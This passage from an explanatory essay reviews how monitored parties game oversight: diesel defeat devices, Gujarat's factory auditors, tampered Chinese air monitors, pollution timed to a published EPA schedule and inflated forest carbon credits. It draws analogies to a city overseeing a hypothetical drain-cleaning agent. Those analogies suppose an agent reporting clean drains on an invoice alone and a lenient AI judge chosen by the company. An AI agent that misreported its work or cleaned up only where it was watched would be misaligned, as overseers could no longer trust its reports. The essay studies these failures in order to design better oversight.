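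The European regulation defines a defeat device as a part of the design that senses temperature, speed or some other parameter "for the purpose of" adjusting the emission controls, and that makes them less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect. Cockerill (2026) notes in the judgment *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* that nobody had accused these carmakers of using Volkswagen's device. The owners alleged some 40 other defeat devices. Only about seven of these allegedly recognised the test, while the rest allegedly worked well in test conditions and less well elsewhere.

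The owners argued that this was enough, and that the controls should work more or less the same on the road as in the test, from −15 to 40°C. Some of the carmakers replied that the law banned only true cheating. Cockerill's reading was much closer to the carmakers': a defeat device has to sense some feature of the test, or the boundary of its conditions, and operate with the purpose of making the controls work better during the test than outside it. Both sides had agreed that the cars did not have to meet the laboratory limits on the road, so high emissions there were not a breach on their own.

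Two devices failed even this narrow test. *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Constable, 2026), a later judgment in the same litigation, summarises how they worked. In one Mercedes, a function that controlled coolant temperature ran on a timer. Under the conditions of the official test, the timer lasted slightly longer than the test. Mercedes' expert had no credible explanation for this.

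In some Peugeot-Citroën cars, the engine split its main injection of fuel in two when seven conditions were met. All seven coincided with the hardest part of the official cycle, and in road tests the split injection ran for one second. Cockerill accepted that its main purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but still counted it as a device that recognised the test, because its design gave the best results in the test. She could therefore infer purpose from how closely a device fitted the test, and the owners did not need a confession or an incriminating email to meet the purpose requirement.

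She also recorded what she would have found on the owners' broader reading, in case a higher court disagreed with her. Constable gives the numbers for four of the carmakers:

| Carmaker | Devices alleged | Prohibited under the ruling | Prohibited on the owners' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Peugeot-Citroën | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Renault | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Nissan | 8 | 0 | 4 |

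The total rises from two to 12 with no change in the cars or the measurements. In the dispute over the A-Lab's compounds, the count likewise depended on whether a disordered version of a target was still the target. But 20 of the 32 allegations would have failed under either reading, some because the device operated only in unusual conditions and others because the owners had not proved any loss of effectiveness.

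That loss was hard to prove. The experts had restored the sample cars' original software and tested them in the laboratory and on the road. According to the High Court's press summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the judge thought that desktop analysis would usually be insufficient without test data, which fits the experience of Domke, who read the code and then drove the car. But she also found the tests difficult to interpret, and she was not entirely satisfied with any of the methods for isolating one setting's effect on nitrogen oxides. Even a good measurement may not identify a cause, because an engine has many settings that act at once.

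The Court of Justice of the European Union reads the same definition more broadly. In *GSMB Invest* (2022), it considered software that kept emissions within the limits only between 15 and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. Without asking whether the software could recognise a test, the court held that it was a defeat device, because drivers in the EU normally meet conditions outside that range.

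Britain had left the EU by then, so the decision did not bind Cockerill, and she declined to follow it. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* reports that she thought the decision rested on flawed legal reasoning and a factual error by the court that had referred the case. She would also have set different limits for normal driving, at 3 to 30°C and altitudes up to about 600 metres. The owners' lawyers argue that she departed from established European law, according to Global Legal Post's *High Court finds largely for manufacturers in ‘behemoth’ diesel emissions litigation*.

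The European reading is more useful to people who breathe the air, because the harm is the same whatever an engineer intended. A court that has to assign blame has better reasons to ask about purpose, but an overseer can often avoid the question. The carmakers' defence depended on a rule that limited emissions in a test but not on the road, and a city that hires an agent can write a different rule. If the contract requires a clear pipe whether or not an inspection has been announced, nobody has to prove why drain 614 was full.

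### Appeals and damages

The ruling left compensation to a trial due to begin on 26 October 2026. At a hearing in July, Constable postponed the trial for every carmaker except Mercedes while the owners sought to appeal. Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reports that Cockerill refused them permission on 8 October and said they would have to apply directly to the Court of Appeal. Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) confirms that their lawyers intend to do so. If the appeal succeeds, the broader reading could revive many of the failed allegations.

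Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win* reports that the carmakers have asked for more than £120 million in interim legal costs, and that the owners have warned their insurance might not cover the bill. Mercedes removed its coolant device in a free software update in December 2015. It has told a London court that it owes the owners nothing because they suffered no losses, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

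## Factory pollution in Gujarat and air monitors in China

American regulators tested Volkswagen's cars themselves, although the cars' software could recognise the tests. Regulators of factory pollution and city air often rely on readings from a hired auditor, a local government or a machine on the polluter's land. Economists have compared such readings with the results of unannounced visits and with satellite data, which gives some idea of how much misreporting each arrangement allows.

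### Auditors whom the factories chose

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory in the class discussed here hired a certified private firm to do its audit. The firm's staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the waste water and boiler smoke, and send a report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

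The rules looked strict. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. A plant that filed no report risked being closed and losing its water and electricity.

Audit prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues estimated in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200–300). An auditor could not have collected and analysed all the samples at that price. The regulator distrusted the audits and gave them only a formal review.

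An overseer can do the same arithmetic when an agent hires people. If a crew charges $15 to clean a drain and the work costs $40 to do, the overseer has good reason to doubt that anybody cleaned it.

### Changing who picks and pays

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half, 233, for a different system covering the audits of 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

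- **Assignment:** The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Pay:** The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** Staff from engineering colleges returned to a random 20% of the audited sites and measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor.
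- **Accuracy bonus:** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks.

The bonus used a score. For each pollutant p,

Δₚ = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the back-checks

The researchers averaged Δₚ separately over six water pollutants and three air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. A score of zero meant perfect agreement. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

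Auditors knew that each visit had a 20% chance of a back-check, but not which sites the colleges would visit. If the draws were independent, an auditor who invented the readings for ten visits had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of at least one back-check. The colleges were certified to audit a different class of plant, so the factories they visited could not hire them as auditors.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers did not warn the auditors or pass the results to the regulator, so the visits show how auditors behaved when they did not expect to be checked.

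### Readings just below the limit

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust) in boiler smoke. The back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered in a narrow band just below the limit:

| Share of particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their auditor | 73% | 19% |
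| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

The back-checks did not show the same cluster, as they would have if it arose because factories had little reason to clean their smoke more than the law requires. The back-checks also included more very clean plants than the auditors' reports did. Apparently some auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring, even when a real measurement would have made the client look better.

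Factories could have caused part of the gap by running their filters properly on the day of the audit, since auditors in both groups arranged their visits in advance. But this would be unlikely to put so many plants' readings in the same narrow band, and the low fees also suggest that auditors invented readings.

Under the old system, 56% of the back-checks across all pollutants met the limits, but the auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. But false reporting continued. The table shows that assigned auditors still put far too many particulate readings in the band just below the limit.

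Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported compliance less often for plants assigned to them than for plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

An AI judge earns no fee that could bias it, but the company being checked can still pick a lenient one. Suppose the company behind the drain agent tries five AI judges and keeps the one that approves the most drains. The city then gets the most lenient judge's verdicts, even though none of them is deliberately false. The city could prevent this by choosing the judge itself.

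### Real emissions

About six months after the last audit visits, survey teams measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. Most of the difference was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

Standard deviations don't show how dirty some of the plants were. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere, and the limit was 30. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre, or twice the limit.

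Yet the share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and mostly stayed above the limits. This is probably because accurate reports put only the worst polluters at much risk of a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

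The average effect also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They give reasons to think the extreme readings were real, including those plants' records of violations. The evidence for more honest reporting is stronger than the evidence for cleaner factories, but few studies of auditing measure the final outcome.

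### Which part worked?

The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant in that system got all the parts. Testing each part separately would have needed many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that the parts would work alone. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked. Back-checks would have less effect if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient would keep getting business. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, the fee would not have covered the cost of the measurements.

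The bonus started a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at the assigned plants had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. There was no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed that season could have caused the jump.

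The experiment lasted only two years, and the article doesn't establish whether Gujarat kept the system or other regulators copied it. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade if back-checkers started colluding with auditors. They estimate that the package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, but call these figures far from definitive.

About 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year under either system. Some were exempt or had closed, but others chose to risk the penalty. Back-checking submitted reports can't catch a plant that submits nothing. An agent's list of jobs could likewise omit one, so the city should keep its own list of drains.

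### Chinese cities lose the pen

China tackled false air pollution readings by automating the monitoring. Previously, local environmental bureaus measured the air and sent the results to the central government, which did not validate them. Local officials' promotions depended partly on meeting targets, and they could leave out the dirtiest hours or write down a lower number.

There were already signs that many Chinese cities were manipulating their readings. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) examined daily data from 2001 to 2010 and found that about half of the cities reported dubious particle levels around the cut-off for a "blue-sky day". As in Gujarat, readings clustered on the favourable side of the cut-off. Checking for this clustering requires no second instrument, but it can't detect a city that lowers all its readings by the same proportion.

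From 2012, the Chinese government connected monitoring stations to a network that sent readings to Beijing and the public in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compares readings before and after the exact date of the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. The stations measured PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) with the same instruments and method throughout, so new equipment could not explain a sudden change.

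Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre as soon as the stations were connected, and the increase lasted. It was equal to 35% of the average after automation (99.5), or about 54% of the implied average before it. Satellite data showed no matching jump, which means the increase came from a change in reporting rather than dirtier air.

The satellite comparison doesn't show how each city produced its low numbers. The new system required at least 20 hours of readings for a daily average, up from 12, so part of the jump may come from hours that stations had previously missed. Some of those gaps could have been unintentional. Greenstone and colleagues also estimated the change separately for 74 cities and found a statistically significant increase in 33. Underreporting tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

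People acted on the new figures. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after the monitors were automated, although the government was also publicising air pollution at the time.

### Smokestack monitors and satellites

City air stations measure the combined pollution from all sources. China also requires large polluters to run continuous monitors in their smokestacks, and from the end of 2013 more than 14,000 firms had to upload hourly readings to public websites.

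Tighter limits on sulphur dioxide from existing coal power plants took effect in China in July 2014. The limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in the more polluted and densely populated "key regions". *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the smokestack readings with satellite measurements of the air within 35 km of each plant. Satellite measurements don't show which chimney the gas came from, so the comparison used 35 plants that made up at least half of the coal power capacity in their surroundings.

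| Change after the new limits | Smokestack monitors | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Other regions (limit of 200) | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| Key regions (limit of 50) | −50.9% | +0.4% |

(These are logarithmic changes, which overstate large falls. The 50.9% is an ordinary fall of about 40%.)

The satellite figure should be smaller than the smokestack figure, because other sources also add sulphur dioxide to the air. When the researchers looked only at plants with at least 70% of the local capacity, the two measurements in the other regions were nearly identical, at about 27%. This is good evidence that the satellite can detect a real reduction.

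The satellite detected no fall in the key regions. The sample there was small, with 190 monthly observations, probably from seven or eight plants, but a real fall of the reported size should still have been visible. If the satellite had picked up the same share of that fall as it did elsewhere, it would have shown a drop of about 33%, more than three standard errors from what it found.

Falsification is the obvious explanation, and Karplus and colleagues found another sign of it. Plants in the key regions sometimes reported that their pollution controls had failed and then stopped supplying data, for 19 days on average. When the data resumed, compliance had improved substantially, while plants elsewhere showed little change after such gaps. Penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limits, so a plant could have paid less for hiding a violation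 than for reporting one.

However, a plant could produce the same discrepancy without altering its readings, by shifting production to boilers that had no monitor. Karplus and colleagues could not rule this out. They also looked for signs that nearby factories had become dirtier and cancelled out the plants' reductions, but found none. Not every plant hid its emissions, since smokestack data from the key regions showed compliance falling from 100% to about 50% when the new limit began.

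### Cotton in the samplers

Real-time transmission protects a reading only after the instrument has taken it. Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the particle samplers of monitoring stations, which filtered the air before it reached the sensor, according to *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026). They sometimes removed the material when the readings became "too low" and put it back when pollution rose. Elsewhere, a common trick was to spray water near the station, which also lowered the readings.

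The instruments in Xi'an could have worked perfectly, and the network could have transmitted their measurements accurately. The central system compared neighbouring stations and raised an alert when their readings were inconsistent, which may be why the officials worried about readings that looked too good. This comparison would not help much if the officials did the same thing to several stations.

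A second instrument outside local control is harder to manipulate. *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs* (2021) summarizes a study in which Turiel and Kaufmann compared local governments' readings with those from American diplomatic buildings between 2015 and 2017, after automation. The results suggested that some local governments still misreported, particularly on high-pollution days.

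In 2016 the central government therefore took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. The arrangement resembled the one in Gujarat. The environment ministry chose the firms and paid them for monitoring, and the cities could do neither. Each firm ran the stations in two groups of cities scattered across the country, and the ministry usually split a province between two firms so that it could compare them.

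A city could still buy other things from its operator. All six firms were large suppliers of environmental monitoring equipment. Fisman and colleagues found that cities began giving their own operator more contracts. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After a city signed a contract with its operator, the stations reported less pollution, but satellite measurements didn't change.

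Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that in cities with such contracts, collusion undid 65–130% of any improvement from the reform. Nobody caught the firms altering readings in exchange for business, but an innocent explanation would have to account for both the promotion pattern and the lack of change in the satellite data.

One condition of the Gujarat design was that the colleges doing the back-checks could not get audit work from the plants. The Chinese operators, by contrast, could sell to the cities they monitored. Fisman and colleagues speculate that a ban on such sales might have put firms off bidding for the monitoring work. A city that hires an inspector for its drains could ask whether the inspector's firm also does business with the cleaning contractors or the agent's operator.

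### Cleaner air one day in six

Even if nobody tampers with an air monitor or its surroundings, its readings can be misleading if people know when it is running. For years, many American monitoring sites measured particles only one day in six, on dates that the EPA published in advance. According to the agency's 1993 figures, a site cost about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 if it ran every day.

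*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on the monitored day with the other five days. Across 1,193 sites, particle pollution was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, which is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was similar across the five unmonitored days and lower only on the monitored day.

Few natural causes follow a six-day cycle, and Zou's further tests make a coincidence less likely. He found no such pattern around sites that measured every day. At 490 sites that shut down, the gap closed afterwards because pollution rose on what would have been monitoring days. Polluters, or whoever coordinated them, had apparently been reducing pollution on those days rather than shifting it to other days.

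The average gap is small, but it exceeded 7% when the county's readings for the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it disappeared when the air had recently been clean. If a 7% gap lasted all year and ground-level pollution followed the satellite data, a county that reported an average of 15 micrograms, the limit at the time, would really have averaged about 15.9.

The timing suggests that local governments are responsible for the gap. They follow the readings closely and face penalties if a county fails. They can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and Zou found that they were 10% more likely to begin a warning on a monitoring day. That amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so warnings alone probably don't explain the gap. The readings were accurate for the conditions of the test, as they were for the Volkswagens on the rollers.

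Later evidence contradicts Zou's finding of no significant gap at sites that measured one day in three, so doubling the number of monitoring days may not be enough. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that pollution near such sites was about 9% higher on days when they were off between 2014 and 2020. Its analysis of one-day-in-six sites was inconclusive. Of 423 sites with any intermittent schedule, 151 (35.7%) had significantly worse air on days when they were off, though some had better air.

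The two studies used different years and different data. The inspectors relied on estimates that combine satellite images with ground monitors, which contribute no data on days when they are off. The missing data alone could create a difference between days when monitors are on and days when they are off, so Zou's simpler satellite data are probably more reliable for judging the cause. The inspectors stress that their results don't indicate malicious behaviour at any particular site.

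They recommended that the EPA stop publishing the schedule widely and regularly screen its monitors against other data. The EPA agreed, but the state and local agencies that run the monitors will still receive the dates, and Zou's evidence suggests that local governments may be coordinating the response to the schedule. Screening seems more promising because it doesn't depend on keeping the schedule secret from the people who run the monitors.

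Local governments can still switch off a monitor that is meant to run every day. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether monitors tended to stop on days when local governments had forecast high pollution. One in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33% fewer samples on such days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. Broken equipment can also cause missing readings, but there is no reason for it to break more often when high pollution is forecast.

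### What remains in local hands

| Design | What it prevented | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned and back-checked auditors in Gujarat | Plants choosing and paying a lenient auditor | Cleaning up for an announced audit, or filing no report |
| Real-time air stations in China | Officials editing a reading before they sent it | Filtering or wetting the air at the sampler |
| Smokestack monitors in China | Reliance on occasional readings taken by hand | Falsified data, gaps and boilers without a monitor |
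| Outside operators in China | City staff running the stations | Other contracts between the city and the operator |
| American monitors on a fixed schedule | The expense of daily measurement | Cutting pollution only on the published days |

A sensor replaces the person who records the reading, but whoever controls the site can still manipulate what it measures. If the city fitted drain 614 with a sensor that transmitted the depth of silt every hour, the agent could no longer report a clean drain based only on an invoice. But a crew could still rinse the spot under the sensor and leave the rest of the pipe blocked. To detect this, the city would need an unannounced visit from someone who gets no other work from the contractors, or a measurement the crew can't tamper with, such as the water level further down the street during a storm.

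## Forest and industrial-gas credits counted against a baseline

A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, that a project has avoided or removed, or so its developers say. Auditors in Gujarat and air stations in China sometimes produced false readings of pollution that could be measured, but a carbon credit depends partly on what would have happened without the project, which nobody can observe. Nearly a quarter of the credits that companies and individuals buy voluntarily come from forest protection projects, known as REDD+ (short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation). Satellites can show that a forest is still standing, but the number of credits also depends on how much of it people would otherwise have cleared.

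### From a forecast to a sale

Most of the projects discussed here sell credits through Verra, which runs the world's largest voluntary carbon registry. The process has five steps:

1. The developer measures past clearing in a wider "reference region" and uses it to forecast how much of the project's forest would disappear without protection. This forecast is the baseline.
2. An outside auditor approves the baseline, and Verra registers the project.
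3. Every one to five years, the developer measures how much forest has gone and subtracts this from the baseline. It also makes a deduction for leakage (clearing that the project has merely pushed elsewhere) and puts some credits into a reserve in case the forest burns later.
4. An auditor checks the result, and Verra issues one credit per tonne.
5. The developer sells the credits, and buyers count them against their own emissions.

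Verra says it issues credits only for reductions that have already happened, never on the basis of developers' predictions. The loss in step 3 is observed from images of the forest, but the developer subtracts it from a baseline that is a forecast.

Leaving out leakage and the reserve, the calculation is

credits = c × (B − L)

where B is the predicted loss in hectares, L is the observed loss, and c is the carbon dioxide that clearing one hectare would release. Suppose a project loses 600 hectares in five years, and each hectare holds 250 tonnes.

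| | Original forecast | Doubled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss without the project | 1,000 ha | 2,000 ha |
| Observed loss | 600 ha | 600 ha |
| Claimed saving | 400 ha | 1,400 ha |
| Credits | 100,000 | 350,000 |

Doubling the forecast multiplies the credits by 3.5, even though every tree count is accurate. The original forecast may also be too high. If the forest would have lost 650 hectares without the project, the project saved 50 hectares and should have received 12,500 credits. In that case, a forecast that was 54% too high produced eight times as many credits as it should have, because the credits depend on a small difference between two larger numbers.

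### Comparison areas

West, Börner and colleagues, in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, tested such forecasts in 2020 using a method called synthetic control. For each of 12 projects, they searched a land registry for rural properties outside the scheme. They then chose a weighted mix of properties that resembled the project in terrain and accessibility and had a similar history of deforestation. The estimated loss without the project in year t is

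Bₜ = Σ wⱼDⱼₜ

where Dⱼₜ is the clearing that satellites recorded on property j that year, and wⱼ is the weight of that property. The weights come from the years before the project, but the clearing comes from the years when it was running. If beef prices fall or the police crack down on illegal logging, clearing should fall on the comparison properties too, and the project gets no credit for it.

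To test the method, West and colleagues first used it to predict clearing before the projects began, when they could have had no effect. It worked reasonably well for 10 of the 12 projects. Once the projects were running, only four consistently lost less forest than their comparison areas. Of these, only Maísa had a gap larger than those the researchers found when they treated ordinary properties as projects. Even at Maísa, nearly 40% of the 50,000 credits may not have represented real reductions.

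The forecasts' main fault was extending old trends. Brazil had sharply reduced deforestation across the Amazon between 2004 and 2012, so forecasts based on earlier years let projects claim credit for reductions the government had achieved. The Suruí project, in an indigenous territory, was the exception. Its developers used a more careful model, which forecast less deforestation than occurred in the comparison areas. But loggers and miners invaded the territory, and the project still lost a lot of forest.

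In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023), West, Wunder and colleagues extended the method to 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. They had no suitable land registry, so they drew circles across each country and picked the ones that best matched each project. They could adequately match 26 sites, and at six of these they found some evidence that the project had reduced clearing. For 18 projects with public baselines, developers had predicted up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimated that 5.5 million of these, or 6.2%, represented real reductions, but buyers had already used 14.6 million credits.

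Those figures come from a January 2023 preprint. The version published in Science that August gives slightly different figures of eight sites and 6.1%.

### Objections to the comparisons

Verra called the results "patently unreliable". Its main complaint, in *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), is that the comparison areas were too different from the project areas. The researchers had matched features such as slope and distance to towns but left out farming practices and access to markets, and they had compared projects on Colombia's Pacific side with land in the Amazon. Verra also argues that researchers can get the results they want by choosing which areas to compare. This worry is reasonable, and West and colleagues raise almost the same one about developers, who have the added incentive of being paid for each credit.

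In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) made more specific objections and said the Science article should be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them worked for Space Intelligence, a satellite-mapping company, and one belonged to an advisory group for Verra's standard. They found that for one project in dense Congolese rainforest, three of the four comparison areas were mostly savanna. When they reran the analysis without one of the filters used to select comparison areas, the result reversed at seven sites. By their stricter tests, 24 of 30 sites had no adequate match.

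Mitchard and colleagues also found mistakes in the arithmetic. West and colleagues had divided the real reductions by the 89 million credits that developers predicted, when Verra had issued only about 65 million. West and colleagues had also used the wrong deforestation totals to convert hectares into carbon. According to Mitchard and colleagues, correcting both errors raises the share of credits backed by real reductions from 6.1% to 9.8%.

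Their objection to the satellite map could matter more. Let d be the share of real clearing that the map detects and f the share of standing forest that it wrongly marks as cleared. If both rates are the same in the project and the comparison area, then

measured saving = true saving × (d − f)

The map's makers estimated d at 0.83 and f at 0.002 in wet tropical forest, so the map would show 83% of the true saving there. Correcting the 9.8% for this raises it only to about 12%. But a study of drier African forests estimated d at 0.19 and f at 0.08, so a project there that stopped all clearing would appear to have stopped 11% of it. Finding no effect at the Tanzanian and Zambian sites is therefore weak evidence that those projects did nothing.

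In a passage that Verra quotes, West and colleagues defended the map by saying they had used it for both the projects and the comparison areas. That answers the charge that the map favoured one side, but not this objection, because equal errors in both still shrink the measured difference between them.

Verra had more praise for a 2022 study by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, which compared small patches of forest in 40 projects with similar patches outside them. In 34 of the projects, deforestation was lower than in the matched patches, and the overall reduction was 47% in the first five years. This finding and that of West and colleagues can both be right, because deforestation rates were low: about 0.2% of the forest a year in the projects and 0.4% in the matched patches. At these rates, a 100,000-hectare project that halves deforestation saves only 200 hectares a year. If its baseline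 implies that it saved 2,000, it will get ten times as many credits as it should.

### The re-evaluations of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Tang, Yang and colleagues, a largely separate team based mostly in China, published the biggest single comparison so far, *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*. They used synthetic controls for 52 projects, splitting some into several units. Of the 66 units, 21 had significantly less deforestation than their comparison areas and 11 had more, according to a press release from iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre where one of the researchers works. Buyers had used 127 million credits by the end of 2022, but only about 35 million of all the credits issued were likely to represent real reductions.

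Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, pooled six evaluations of 44 projects. They estimated that 36 of the projects had reduced deforestation, although only 12 of the reductions were statistically significant. In total, the projects claimed to have prevented 10.7 times as much deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5).

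| Evaluation | Projects compared with their claims | Share of the claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues, 2023 | 18 | 6%, or about 10% with the arithmetic corrected |
| Tang and colleagues, 2025 | 48 | 13% |
| Swinfield and colleagues, 2026 | 44 | 9% |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, 2026 | 23 | 26% |

(The 13% is iDiv's figure. Its totals of 35 million real credits out of 228 million work out at 15%.)

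The four results are not independent, because Swinfield and colleagues' estimate draws on the other three research groups' work and West is one of its co-authors. The highest figure may partly reflect which projects the researchers could include. Nine large projects issued most of the excess credits, and when Swinfield and colleagues left them out, the remaining projects' claims were about four times too high, close to the figure in the last row of the table.

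Swinfield and colleagues also tested the objection about satellite maps. In 36 project areas, the median forest loss was 0.26% a year on the European Union's map of tropical forests and 0.17% on the developers' own maps. West and colleagues used a different map in 2023, and the developers hadn't published enough data to repeat the test in their reference regions. The result still makes it unlikely that insensitive maps explain the whole discrepancy.

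Verra's complaint about missing local causes is harder to test, because nobody can match forests on something they haven't measured. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) asked how strong a missing cause would have to be to support the projects' claims. It would have to increase deforestation and also make developers more likely to choose the area. The researchers compared the required strength with that of travel time to the nearest town, the strongest factor they had measured.

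Five of the 23 projects had claimed less than the researchers estimated, so their claims were already defensible. If the analysis missed a cause as strong as travel time, 10 claims would be defensible. That number would rise to 15 if the missing cause were twice as strong as travel time, and to 17 if it were three times as strong. The paper's title is therefore a little too confident, since a strong enough missing cause could account for many of the claims. But nobody has identified such a cause, and it would have to act in the same direction in forests across several countries.

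The evidence is strong that projects received too many credits in total, but much weaker on the exact multiple or on any particular project. It also indicates that most projects probably protected some forest, although some newspapers called the credits "worthless" in 2023. Julia Jones, one of the researchers, says in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "'bad credits' do not necessarily mean 'bad projects'".

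### Where the extra credits came from

Swinfield and colleagues had enough data on 17 projects to start from the independent estimate of avoided deforestation and replace one component at a time with the developer's version.

| Ingredient changed | Median avoided deforestation, per year |
|---|---|
| None (independent estimate) | 0.18% |
| The developer's count of loss inside the project | 0.20% |
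| The developer's reference region in place of matched areas | 0.64% |
| An adjustment for developers' maps, which detect less clearing | 0.35% |
| The developer's forecasting model (the certified claim) | 0.95% |

Most of the error came from the choice of reference region and the forecasting model. Almost none came from the count of trees lost inside the project, which is the part a satellite can check. The sample is small and the researchers inferred the fourth row indirectly, so the split between the reference region and the model is uncertain.

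One project in Peru shows how a reference region can mislead. The region was right next to the project but easier to reach. Travel from the nearest healthcare, the study's measure of accessibility, took an average of 13.8 hours to places in the region and 25.5 hours to places in the project. The region had also already lost more of its forest. Loggers and farmers tend to clear the forest they can get to, so past forest loss in the region was a poor guide to how much the project area would lose.

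### What the auditors checked

In 2025 Cynthia Giles, a former senior official at the EPA, and the law professor Cary Coglianese examined 95 Verra projects that had passed an audit but that earlier research had found to be significantly over-credited. Of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024, 64% had approved at least one of these projects, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025). Giles and Coglianese deliberately chose bad projects, so this doesn't show how often auditors fail, but the failures are hard to blame on a few careless firms.

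Drilled, a climate news outlet, reports that organisations choose and pay their own auditors. The same arrangement produced the many readings just below the limit in Gujarat. The incentives may be worse here, because sellers, buyers and registries all gain when a project claims more credits. A company that buys a credit for a forest that was never in danger can still put it in its accounts, and nothing in its own operations will reveal the problem, whereas a city that pays for a drain that is still blocked will eventually see the street flood.

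Many of the baselines complied with the rules, so better incentives for auditors would not have fixed them. An auditor's job was to check a project against Verra's standard and the approved method that the developer had chosen. *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024) applied the key assumptions of four approved methods to the same four projects. On average, a project's highest baseline was more than 14 times its lowest.

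Differences between the methods determine how many credits a project gets. One applies the reference region's rate of clearing to the project, discounting it as forest becomes scarce. Two others use a computer model to map where future clearing is most likely, and count only the clearing predicted inside the project. Several kinds of model are allowed, and they can produce contradictory maps that are equally valid under the rules. Another method requires the reference region to share certain features with the project but sets no limit on how far they can differ.

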